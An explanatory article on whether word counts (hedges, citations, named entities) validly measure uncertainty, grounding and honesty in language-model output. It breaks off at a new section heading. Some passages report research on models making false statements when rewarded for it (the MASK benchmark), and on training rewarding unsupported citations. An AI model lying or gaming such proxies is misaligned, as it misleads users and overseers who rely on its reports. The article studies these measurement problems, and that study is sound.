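# Measuring uncertainty, grounding and honesty by counting words: how valid the counts are and what happens when they are optimized

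## What is a lexical proxy, and what is it meant to measure?

A lexical proxy is a count of words or other visible items in a text, used to estimate a quality that can't be counted directly. Researchers may count words such as "might" and "perhaps" to estimate how uncertain an answer is. They may count a report's references to judge its grounding, meaning how far identifiable sources support its claims. Some who study honesty count names, places, dates and quantities, on the theory that people describing real events can give more of these details. Much of the research checking such counts used texts written by people. Researchers now also apply the counts to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, whose output is far too large to check by hand.

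A count's target quality is the quality it is meant to measure. Social scientists would call this a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats separating constructs from their measurements as the core of measurement theory. With word counts, the two are easy to confuse. For example, "hedging" can mean both the words on the page and the doubt they suggest.

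### Scoring one paragraph

Here is an invented scrap of local history, 40 words long if each year counts as a word:

> The bridge at Orrvik probably opened in 1931. Berg (1998) credits the design to Marta Lind, who may have trained in Copenhagen. The mayor clearly paid more than planned, and Holm (2007) adds that perhaps 60 workers lost their jobs.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, and a booster is one that strengthens it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists twelve hedges and seven boosters. It counts only whole words, so "mayor" does not match "may", and it ignores any hedge or booster with a negation in the three words before it, as in "not clearly".

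| Proxy | What matches | Arithmetic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge rate | probably, may, perhaps | 3 ÷ 40 | 7.5 per 100 words |
| Citation count | Berg (1998), Holm (2007) | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Named-entity density | Orrvik, 1931, Marta, Lind, Copenhagen, 60 | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |

There is also one booster, "clearly", which some researchers would subtract from the hedges.

Even here the scorer has choices to make. Counting the names and years inside the citations gives a named-entity density of 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, but then every new reference raises two of the proxies at once. The hedge count depends on the word list. The list in *Who Flips?* (2026) includes "but" and "while", omits "probably", and matches strings even inside longer words, so "mayor" would count as a hedge because it contains "may". The paper calls its lists "lightweight proxies" and warns against drawing causal conclusions from the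 results. Linguists would call "Berg credits the design to" an evidential marker, a phrase that gives the source of a claim. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) points out that evidentials can signal either certainty or doubt, so Berg's name may lend the claim authority or distance the writer from it.

Orrvik, Lind, Berg and Holm do not exist. The scores would be the same if they did.

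### What the counts are supposed to measure

People use "uncertainty" and "confidence" to refer to four different things. Expressed uncertainty is how unsure a text sounds to a reader. Intrinsic confidence is how strongly a model favors its answer, whatever the wording. Correctness is whether the answer matches the facts. Calibration is whether stated confidence agrees with the share of answers that are correct.

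Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured expressed uncertainty and intrinsic confidence separately. To measure expressed uncertainty, they recruited ten crowdworkers in each of seven languages to read hedged answers and give the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to attach to each. They measured intrinsic confidence without using the wording, either by taking the probabilities that a model assigned to the options of a multiple-choice question or by asking the same question repeatedly and recording how often the model gave each answer.

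Politeness alone can lead people to express uncertainty they don't feel. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a person can write without any doubt that the reader misunderstood. Models show something similar. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied the social setting, which gave no new information about the trivia. When a model had to speak as a citizen to a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in words and numbers together. In a neutral setting, most models used only one of these or neither.

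A model can also have high intrinsic confidence in a wrong answer, as when it names the same wrong capital in all twenty samples. Calibration differs from both confidence and correctness because it is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, while one that is right 95% of the time and always states 60% is useful but badly calibrated.

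Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 60 answers and gets 45 right (75%), then states 60% on 40 answers and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. To calculate this error from words, researchers must first assign a probability to a word such as "possible", and Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and interpreted that word to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%.

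Grounding also covers several distinct properties. A citation count goes up by one whether or not the reference exists. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats existence as independent of citation support, which is whether a real passage backs the claim attached to it. Berg's book could be real and about the right bridge, yet never mention a designer. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), on an AI agent for sustainable finance, also requires the model to have used the document in producing the statement, so a matching reference attached afterwards would fail. Truth is separate from all of these. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct while its citations do not support it. A claim can also be supported but false, as when a writer faithfully reports a source that is wrong.

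The last pair is honesty and truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Their running example is an AI weather reporter that works from instrument readings. If the wind gauge jams at zero on a windy day and the reporter has no sign of this, its answer "no wind" is honest but false. An answer can also be dishonest but true, as when a witness who believes a shop was open swears it was closed and happens to be right.

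Formally, Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if no alternative is more probable given the agent's beliefs. An unhedged answer can therefore be honest even if the agent gives it a probability of 40%, as long as every alternative is less likely. So even a hedge count that tracked confidence perfectly would be a poor test of honesty in this sense.

A model's beliefs are also hard to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model judges to be true. To work around this, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting publicity, and record what it asserts. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, treat a consistent reply as the model's belief,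 and count an assertion that contradicts it as a lie. Their honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers don't lower it.

### Why people count anyway

The direct measurements are much harder to make. Terranova and colleagues observe that the providers of leading commercial models often withhold token probabilities, and that repeated sampling quickly becomes expensive. Checking correctness requires knowing the facts, and checking citation support requires opening the sources. Counting words requires only the text. It gives the same result on every run, anyone can see which words were counted, and it works as well on an old letter as on the output of a withdrawn model.

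A simple count is enough when the claim is about a total and nobody needs to know which particular answers to distrust. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge fell on a wrong answer, at least 59.5% of its responses were wrong and unhedged.

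### What makes a count valid

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity in *Measuring what Matters* as how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. They reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests of language models) and found that 53.4% of the articles describing them offered evidence of construct validity. Word counts need such evidence too, and it can be gathered in several ways.

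A count can be checked against human judgment, since texts with more hedges should sound less certain to readers. It can also be checked against an outside fact, such as whether the hedged answers are the wrong ones. *AutoMetrics* (2025) uses the term criterion validity for correlation with a reference standard, which in language research has usually meant human labels. A good count should also have what psychologists call discriminant validity, meaning that it does not just measure a related quality. A hedge rate lacks this if it tracks politeness as closely as it tracks doubt.

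Another requirement is stability. *AutoMetrics* requires a metric to give consistent scores when a text changes but its quality does not. If "it would not surprise anyone if" replaced "perhaps" in the Orrvik paragraph, the sentence would sound about as unsure as before, but the hedge count would fall by one. A count must also remain useful from one domain to another. *U-Space* (2026) scored models' written reasoning by the number of distinct doubt words it contained. Cue words appeared in 23% to 34% of the reasoning traces from Google's Gemma 4 overall, but in only 4% on a set of trivia questions, where the count was almost useless for ranking because nearly all the traces scored zero.

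Most of the evidence on these points is reported as one of two statistics, correlation or AUROC. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relation. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five invented answers show how each statistic works.

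| Answer | Hedges | Doubt heard by a reader (0–10) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | 4 | no |
| C | 2 | 3 | yes |
| D | 3 | 6 | no |
| E | 4 | 9 | yes |

Ranking the answers by hedges gives the same order as ranking them by doubt, except that B and C swap places. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. Here it is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, so the hedge count is a valid measure of how uncertain these answers sound. But it does not help find the errors. Two answers are wrong and three are right, which makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has more hedges in three of them (B against A, D against A, D against C), so the AUROC is 3/6 = 0.5, which is no better than chance.

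Real figures can be nearly as lopsided. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a clear difference. But if one wrong and one right answer are drawn at random, they tie about 70% of the time, either because both contain a hedge or, far more often, because neither does. Only the wrong answer contains a hedge in about 22% of pairs. Adding half the ties to this gives roughly 0.57, close to the 0.56 that the researchers report for their three-level coding.

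Correlations can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. Using accuracy to measure honesty would therefore have tended to rank the less honest models higher.

### Preferences, rewards and judges

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then shape how it answers through further training, called post-training. They typically start with written examples of good answers. Then they collect preferences by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use many of these choices to train a preference model (or reward model), which scores an answer by how much a judge would like it. The language model then produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training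 makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". The preferred answer only has to be judged better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Lambert also warns that a preference for long answers or certain formatting can pass from the data into the model.

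The judge can also be a large language model that grades or compares texts, called an LLM judge. Both developers and researchers use LLM judges heavily. Ren and colleagues used one to determine what each reply asserted, and the final verdicts matched human labels 86.4% of the time on 150 hand-checked examples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* lists the known faults of such judges, including a preference for their own output, sensitivity to length, and inconsistent verdicts.

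Sometimes a short program can supply the reward. In Lambert's example, the program checks whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with "g", as the prompt requested. A program can also compute a hedge rate or a citation count, so a developer can reward either one directly. A count can also affect the reward without anyone choosing it. According to *Verified Misguidance* (2026), earlier studies found that users think an answer is more credible when it has more citations, whether or not the sources support it. If the people or models judging the answers react the same way, a preference model trained on their choices may learn to favor citations even when the sources don't support the answer.

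Any process that favors texts with a higher score on a measure puts optimization pressure on that measure. Examples are training, an editor's request for more sources, and a prompt to sound less sure. Under such pressure, a measure tends to stop tracking its target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. Each of the three counts therefore has to pass two tests. It must track its target in texts that nobody wrote for the score, and it must still do so when a writer or a training process optimizes for the score.

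## Do hedge counts match how certain a text seems to readers?

Hedge counts match how certain a text seems to readers only moderately. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared hedge counts with people's ratings of how certain scientific findings sounded, and the correlation was 0.55. That is far better than chance, but too weak for the count to be a good guide to how certain a single sentence seems. The mismatch comes partly from the word lists and the rules for matching them, and partly from readers' disagreement over how much doubt a word like "possible" conveys.

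### Where the word lists come from

Terranova and colleagues trace the idea of a hedge to the linguist George Lakoff, who in 1973 challenged the view that a sentence is simply true or false. Lakoff argued that many concepts have vague boundaries, so things can belong to a category to different degrees, and that hedges make things "fuzzier" or "less fuzzy". In "a tomato is technically a fruit", for example, "technically" describes how the tomato fits the category, not how sure the speaker is. Later linguists focused more on how committed the speaker is to the claim, which is the sense that matters for measuring uncertainty.

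Ken Hyland, who studies academic writing, compiled the best-known lists of hedges and boosters in applied linguistics. They contain 98 hedges and 62 boosters, according to *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026). Social scientists more often use LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in preset categories. In the version that Chen used, the "tentative" category has 52 words and the "certainty" category has 38.

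In 2010, CoNLL, a yearly conference on language processing, held a competition in hedge detection. Two linguists marked the words that made sentences uncertain in biology papers and Wikipedia articles, and a third reviewed their disagreements. Programs then had to identify the uncertain sentences. *You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) reports the Wikipedia results in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are uncertain) with recall (the share of uncertain sentences that are flagged). The best program in 2010 scored 60.2, and Katerenchuk and Levitan's best scored 70.24. Another of their models scored 55.67 using only each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on). About 23% of the sentences were uncertain, so a program that flagged every sentence would score about 37.

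Scores on the biology papers were much higher, up to 86.22. The Wikipedia articles were harder partly because the linguists also marked "weasel words", phrases such as "some believe" that hint at support without giving any. Katerenchuk and Levitan give "clearly" as another weasel word and "everyone" as another hedge. But most lists class "clearly" as a booster, and Chen counts "everyone" as a sign of certainty, so even experts can classify the same word in opposite ways. The linguists did not rate how uncertain each sentence sounded, so even a score of 100 would not show whether readers hear more doubt when there are more hedges.

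### From a text to a score

The short list used on the Orrvik paragraph comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which prints its rules in full. The program converts the text to lower case and looks for whole words, except for the stems "seem" and "appear", which match any word that begins with them. This avoids listing "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly" separately, but it also counts "appearance".

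The program ignores a matched word if any of the three words before it is a negation, so "not clearly" scores zero instead of counting as a hedge. The three-word window can also be too wide or too narrow. In "It was no accident, perhaps", the program would ignore "perhaps" because "no" comes two words earlier. In "not, as the mayor says, clearly", it would count "clearly" as a booster because "not" is too far away.

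The last step, dividing by length, makes the scores of short texts unstable. A single "maybe" in a ten-word reply would give 10 hedges per 100 words, so the researchers left out explanations of fewer than 20 words.

Choosing which words to count is harder. The researchers considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which appear often in the moral advice they were studying, and checked 200 random examples of them. None was a hedge, and about two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". They also left out "however", "although" and "while" because these words organize a text rather than express a stance. *Who Flips?* includes all three, along with "but", "yet" and "despite", because it defines hedges more broadly, as signs of uncertainty, qualification or softening. Chen's list has 14 hedges, including "risk" and "depends" but not "may". Its 13 emphatic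 words include "never", "must", "everyone" and "everything".

Two invented 20-word sentences show how much these choices can matter. In each, one match adds 5 to the count per 100 words.

> A. The bridge is sound, but engineers replaced the whole deck while traffic waited, because the mayor wanted no further risk.
>
> B. The archivist is not absolutely certain who designed it; the signature may be a copy, and everyone involved seems unsure.

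The scores below are hedges minus boosters, so a higher score should mean a less certain sentence.

| Word list | Matches in A | Score for A | Matches in B | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | none | 0 | Hedges: may, seems | 10 |
| *Who Flips?* | Hedges: but, while, "may" in "mayor" | 15 | Hedge: may. Booster: absolutely | 0 |
| Chen | Hedge: risk | 5 | Hedge: seems. Boosters: absolutely, certain, everyone | −10 |

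Most readers would find A sure and B doubtful, but only the narrow list from the study of moral judgment ranks A as more certain than B. Its negation rule excludes the "absolutely" in B from the count. *Who Flips?* states no such rule, and Chen's rule applies only to positive and negative words such as "growth" and "crisis". None of the lists contains "unsure", the clearest sign of doubt in either sentence.

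Both papers with broader lists report hedges and boosters separately, but counting hedges alone would not fix the result here. *Who Flips?* would still give A the higher score, and Chen's list would give a tie. The two example sentences exaggerate the problem, since they contain several difficult cases in only 40 words. In longer texts, many of these errors would cancel out unless they all pushed the score in the same direction.

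### Tests against human ratings

Pei and Jurgens collected sentences reporting scientific findings from news stories and paper abstracts. Trained annotators rated how certain each finding sounded on a six-point scale. These ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of hedges, so the counts account for about 30% of the variation in the ratings (0.55² ≈ 0.30). No count could have accounted for all of it, because the annotators did not fully agree. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is good for this kind of task.

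The correlation of 0.55 may overstate how well hedge counts match readers' judgments. Most sentences in scientific writing sound certain, so Pei and Jurgens chose their first 1,000 findings to include more hedged ones. Half had no hedges, 35% had one and 15% had two or more. Widening the spread of hedge counts in this way tends to raise the correlation, so a random sample would probably give a lower one.

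They also trained a simple regression to predict the ratings from how often each hedge word occurred. On findings it had not seen, its predictions correlated with the ratings at −0.02, no better than guessing. A regression using all the words in a sentence reached 0.55, and SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, reached 0.63. Surprisingly, the hedge regression did much worse than a plain count, possibly because it had to learn a separate weight for every hedge, many of them rare, from only about a thousand examples.

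Some sentences express doubt without any listed word. Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which contains no hedges but sounds very uncertain. What the writer is hedging also matters. Findings sounded much less certain when the doubt was about whether something was true or what people should do about it, but doubt about a number, as in "approximately 250 individuals", made little difference. A count that includes both "approximately" and "possibly" weights them equally.

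### How people turn words into numbers

Another way to test the lists is to ask people what probability each phrase conveys. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) did this with 94 people and 14 expressions. A sentence might say that Maria believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets. Participants estimated how probable Maria thought this was, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. They knew nothing about Maria's boss, so their own beliefs were unlikely to affect their answers. Each person rated every expression twice, which gave 188 answers per expression.

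As a group, the participants consistently gave stronger expressions higher numbers. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and Haller, 2022) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The studies broadly agreed on 35 expressions, whose average values rose in a roughly straight line from the weakest to the strongest, but results varied considerably between studies.

Individual readers vary much more than these averages suggest. Ulmer and colleagues, for example, cite a range of 17% to 89% for "possible". A score based on average readings can therefore work fairly well for comparing two large collections of text but still fail to predict how certain a single sentence will seem to a particular reader.

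Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, drew on the meta-analysis to give each phrase a range of probabilities. They chose the boundaries themselves, and the ranges that real readers give to different phrases overlap.

| Phrase | Probability range |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–30% |
| Somewhat doubtful | 30–40% |
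| Possible | 40–55% |
| Likely | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 80–90% |

A hedge count ignores these differences. On the narrow list, "very likely" and "possibly" each count as one hedge. "Unlikely" is not counted, because the program matches "likely" only as a whole word.

Probability also differs from certainty. Someone who calls a claim "almost impossible" is fairly sure it is false, so a reader could reasonably rate the claim as improbable and the writer as certain. The annotators who rated scientific findings judged certainty, while Maria's readers judged probability, so the two kinds of study test the lists against slightly different judgments.

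### What changes when a language model reads the sentences

Chen's study shows the risk of relying on word counts without checking them. It covers 85 YouTube interviews with the investors Ray Dalio and Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. For each month, Chen counted negative words, such as "crisis" and "debt", and emphatic words, such as "absolutely" and "never". The two counts had a correlation of 0.851 for Dalio, which makes it look as if he sounded more certain when he was gloomier. The correlations for the other three speakers ranged from 0.725 to 0.932, and the LIWC and Hyland word lists gave similar results.

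Chen then had a large language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, label each of the 32,625 sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. Dalio's correlation fell to 0.206, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only 21 months of data. Wood's and Zeihan's became negative, though neither was statistically significant. According to the model's labels, more negative months were also more hedged, with correlations between 0.679 and 0.875 for everyone except Dalio, at 0.296.

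To find out why the methods disagreed, Chen looked at 547 sentences in which Dalio used at least one emphatic word. The model had labeled 223 of them (41%) as hedged or neutral. Chen sorts the word list's errors into three types:

- **Syntactic blindness** is a failure to see how words affect one another. Dalio says he can be confident of some things, "but never absolutely totally confident", and the program counts both "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty.
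- **Polysemy blindness** is a failure to tell apart the meanings of one word. In "a certain body", "certain" means "particular", but it still counts as emphatic.
- **Categorical absence** means that a softening word is not in any category. The program counts "everything" in "almost everything" and has no entry for "almost" or "I think". (Chen also gives "maybe" as an example, although it is on the printed list of hedges.)

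Some word lists have these faults to a lesser degree than others, though Chen argues that all lists have them. Chen's paper prints five of Dalio's sentences that the program wrongly scored as emphatic. The narrow list would find no boosters in them, because it leaves out "never", "certain" and "everyone", and its negation rule removes "absolutely". It would still miss the hedging in four of the five. Even a careful list that avoids many false matches cannot find doubt that the speaker expresses in words outside the list.

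These errors may not explain the whole drop from 0.851 to 0.206, because Chen also changed how the scores adjust for length. The word-list formula, as printed, divides a month's total matches by the average length of that month's interviews, not by their combined length. Suppose Dalio gives one interview in March and five in April, each 30,000 characters long with ten negative words and five emphatic ones. The negative score rises from 10 to 50 and the emphatic score from 5 to 25, although his way of speaking has not changed. Months with more interviews would therefore have higher negative and emphatic scores, and this alone would produce a positive correlation.

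The language model's scores are shares of sentences, so the number of interviews does not affect them in this way. The formula would also explain why, in the word counts, negative words correlated with hedges (0.797 to 0.883) about as strongly as with emphatic words. If the program followed the printed formula, part of the drop comes from the arithmetic rather than from misread words.

The other weakness is that Chen compared the word list with a language model instead of human raters. The result shows that the two automatic methods disagree, and the printed examples suggest that the model often reads the sentences better. Chen also ran GPT-5.4 on ten samples of 100 sentences and found similar average correlations, but the two models could still have labelled individual sentences differently, and people might have disagreed with both. In these samples, negative sentences were no more likely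 to be hedged than others, so the pattern in the monthly figures did not appear sentence by sentence.

A language model's prior beliefs can also affect how it interprets a hedge. Belem and colleagues tested ten models, and seven turned expressions of uncertainty into numbers much as people do. But the models' answers depended far more than people's did on whether the statement was true. When ChatGPT wrote headlines for two matching passages that both used "probable", it wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are driving climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. A model labeling Dalio's warnings about debt could make the same mistake and rate predictions as more certain when they fit its prior beliefs.

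### Graded lexicons

A graded lexicon gives each phrase a strength instead of counting every hedge as one. The most detailed kind gives each phrase a distribution, which shows how confident the phrase sounds on average and how much readers differ. Researchers often use a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean, a larger α + β makes the curve narrower. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are about 0.12 and 0.04. The first would suit a phrase that readers interpret in different ways, and the second a phrase on which they nearly agree.

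Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built such a lexicon to help models reword their answers. They collected expressions ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt" and had a model put each one into 20 sentences whose truth nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three other models each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. The researchers then fitted a Beta distribution to the scores for each expression, up to 180 in all.

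The three models' scores agreed well with human ratings on a separate set of statements, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation for hedge counts was 0.55, but the comparison is unfair because the sentences were different and the prompt showed the models average human ratings of various phrases from the same dataset that Yeh and colleagues used for the test. The width of each distribution reflects variation among three models, 20 sentences and repeated runs, so it may differ from how much human readers disagree.

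Terranova and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to the intervals that readers gave for each of 560 expressions, 80 in each of seven languages. To score a new expression, their best method finds the most similar expressions in the collection and averages their values. Its estimates of average confidence were off by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.183 for a language model they trained for the task.

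They also checked the English expressions against Hyland's hedges and found that 67.5% contained at least one. Some of the rest conveyed high confidence, so they don't belong on a list of hedges. But the figure still suggests that models convey confidence in many ways that a traditional list would miss.

A graded lexicon can be almost as easy to inspect as a simple count, since anyone can look up a phrase's value, but it also needs a rule for combining phrases. "I think it is probably fine" contains two hedges, and adding or averaging their strengths may not match how confident the sentence sounds to a reader. Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by having models score the complete answer, but then readers can't see exactly which words produced the score.

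### Hedges that express politeness

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) describes conversational receptiveness, which means showing a willingness to engage with someone else's view while still disagreeing with it. Its marks include polite hedging, acknowledging the other person's view and stressing points of agreement. In one of the paper's examples, a user likes a poem, and the model says it can understand why before adding, "However, I think it has important flaws". The judgment is clear, but the list in *Who Flips?* would count "however" as a hedge.

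Isley and colleagues also had a model rewrite blunt Reddit comments to be more receptive without changing their conclusions. The rewrites scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on receptiveness, and 97.9% of them contained the same verdict on who was in the wrong. So writers can soften the tone of a judgment considerably without changing the judgment.

Receptiveness is also hard to measure by counting words. On 2,860 texts that people had rated for receptiveness, scores from a program using word counts and similar features had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings. When a language model scored the features instead, the correlation was 0.48. The raters did not judge certainty, so the study cannot show how often polite hedges make a speaker sound unsure. That would require people to rate the same texts for both receptiveness and certainty.

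### Differences between languages

Translating an English list of hedges is not enough to measure hedging in another language. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Japanese speakers often soften a claim with a particle at the end of the sentence, while English and French speakers rely more on modal verbs and adverbs. A translated list of words like "perhaps" would miss those particles.

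Readers' ratings also differed between languages, most of all for the weakest and strongest expressions. Italian and Hindi speakers rated low-confidence expressions higher than other speakers did, and Japanese speakers rated high-confidence expressions lower. On average across all the expressions, English readers gave a range of 39% to 61%, while Italian readers gave 47% to 69%. A program that assigned the same number to a phrase and its translation could therefore rate Italian answers as less confident than they sound to Italians.

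These differences might not come only from the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions separately in each language, so the Italian ones may have been stronger. Each language also had only seven to ten readers after Terranova and colleagues excluded anyone who rated a weak expression very high or a strong one very low. This rule removes careless answers, but it may also remove people who really read the phrases differently, so the true spread could be wider than the published one.

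## Do a model's hedges show when it is wrong?

A hedged answer is more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, but most wrong answers contain no hedge at all. Hedges are also only loosely related to how strongly a model favors its answer. How doubtful the hedges sound to readers is a separate question. The best results come from asking models to hedge and having a second model read the whole answer, but how much the hedges contribute is unclear.

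### Most errors have no hedge

*Wrong with Confidence* examined hedges that models used without being asked to. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model can only guess which chief is meant, so it should either ask or sound unsure.

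Two of the researchers then coded the wording of each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or qualified, which covered words like "likely" as well as plain statements. If replies that gave no answer are left out, the published percentages imply these counts:

| Wording | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
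| All answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

If hedging were unrelated to correctness, a gap as large as the one above (24.7% of wrong answers hedged, against 11.1% of right ones) would appear in only about 2 of every 10,000 studies. But a significance test only checks for any difference at all, and with enough answers even a tiny one would pass. The usefulness of hedges for detecting errors depends on how many errors they catch and how many false alarms they give.

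Someone who rechecked only the hedged answers would catch 128 errors and miss 390. A hedge is worth noticing, because 64.0% of hedged answers are wrong, compared with 44.3% of all answers. But 40.2% of unhedged answers are also wrong, so an unhedged answer is only slightly less likely to be wrong than the average answer, which is why the AUROC is only 0.56.

Hedges also did not show which answers were guesses. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They named the person or thing they had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

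The models were prompted to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The coding was also less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because the two raters at first agreed only moderately about the wording (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. A word list that includes "likely" would find more hedges than the raters did, and might be slightly better or worse at showing when a model is wrong.

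### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

An unhedged error can still be an accurate report of what the model favors, if it would give the same wrong answer every time. To check for this, researchers compare the wording with intrinsic confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, called the agreement between the two "faithfulness" and gave it a formula. For an answer that makes one claim,

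faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is an LLM judge's estimate of the probability that a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. The model answers the same question 20 more times, and its confidence is 1 minus the share of those answers that contradict the original. A longer answer gets the average over its claims.

Suppose a model answers "I think the bridge opened in 1931", and the judge gives this a decisiveness of 0.8. Eight of the 20 new answers give another year, so the confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6 and the faithfulness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The same claim in other words would score differently:

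| Wording | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "I think the bridge opened in 1931." | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "I'm not sure, but it may have opened in 1931." | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If all 20 answers had agreed on 1931, the order would reverse, because the scoring penalizes needless hedging as much as missing hedging. None of these scores depends on the year the bridge actually opened.

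Yona and colleagues tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, though on the harder of two question sets even the most confident model had an average confidence of only about 0.8. The researchers measured faithfulness, meaning how well a model's hedging matches its confidence. They gave every level of confidence from 0 to 1 equal weight, so a model that always sounds sure scores 0.5. When they told the models to hedge if uncertain, 18 of the 20 results were still below 0.6, and the best was 0.70. The models hedged some answers they were confident in and stated some uncertain ones without hedging.

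A model could raise its average by hedging every answer equally. If it worded every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, it would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than any model in the study, but its hedges would give no information about which answers it favored.

A model's words may not match its confidence because it has no good estimate of that confidence, or because it is bad at putting a probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the second possibility by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models 100 estimates of the chance of some event, such as a flood. For each estimate, the model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently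 stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases the model never used.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", and giving them the summary statistics did not help. The uncertainty task may have been unfair. For an event with a roughly even chance, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from less than 2 to about 7 percentage points, so a careful person might call all of these predictions fairly certain. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored the answers against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

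So at least one recent model can choose a suitable phrase from a list for a known probability. If its hedges still don't match its own confidence, the cause is more likely to be a poor estimate of that confidence than trouble choosing the words.

### Does "probably" keep one meaning?

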